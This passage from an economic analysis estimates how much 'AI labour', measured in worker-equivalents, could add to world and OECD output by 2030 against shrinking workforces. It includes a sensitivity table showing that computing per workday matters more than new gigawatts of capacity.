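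The middle estimate adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to world growth when spread over five years. That is similar to the median of 0.5 points in the studies that the Bank for International Settlements reviewed, though their methods were quite different. In OECD countries, it would add 1.4 to 2.2 points a year, which is more than most economists expect. This higher figure assumes that rich countries use all the AI labour and that all of it does work that somebody would otherwise have to do.

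If employment in OECD countries falls in line with the working-age population, by a little over 0.2% a year, they will lose about 7 million workers in five years. The cautious estimate of AI labour, 6.5 million worker-equivalents, would nearly make up for that loss. The OECD also expects yearly growth per head to slow by 0.4 percentage points. To offset that as well, AI labour would have to add about 2% to output over the same five years. The cautious estimate falls well short of this, but the price-based estimate, as published, is enough.

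These comparisons assume that AI labour can go where workers are missing, which it cannot yet do in care, construction and other physical work.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the middle estimate of 130 million worker-equivalents:

| Input | Range | Worker-equivalents in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains in model efficiency, for work of constant difficulty | None to threefold a year | 130 million to 10.5 billion |
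| Tokens per workday | 240 million to 7 million | 6.5 million to 220 million |
| Share of peak speed that chips reach | 5% to 65% | 22 million to 280 million |
| New AI capacity | 50 to 290 GW | 72 million to 420 million |
| Share of capacity for inference | 25% to 80% | 65 million to 210 million |
| Average draw, as a share of capacity | 50% to 80% | 110 million to 170 million |

The low end for capacity is the 50 GW of large AI sites already under construction. The high end is roughly what chip factories could supply between 2026 and 2030 if AI used half the world's EUV tools. Running that many chips would take far more power than anyone now plans to add.

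The computing AI needs to do a workday's work matters much more than the number of gigawatts. Tripling the new capacity from 90 to 270 GW would triple AI labour but cost trillions of dollars. One more year of efficiency gains at the recent pace would also triple AI labour on any task that AI can already do. In the energy model, too, tokens per workday had the largest effect on the result.

Up to about 100 million worker-equivalents of AI labour worldwide, the rise in output depends mostly on the computing needed per workday of AI labour, because almost every additional worker-equivalent can be put to useful work. Beyond a billion or so, it depends mostly on the share of work that AI can do. That share sets a ceiling on the rise in output, which extra data centres cannot lift. Raising the share from a quarter to a half would lift the ceiling from 19% to 52%, even if nobody changed jobs.
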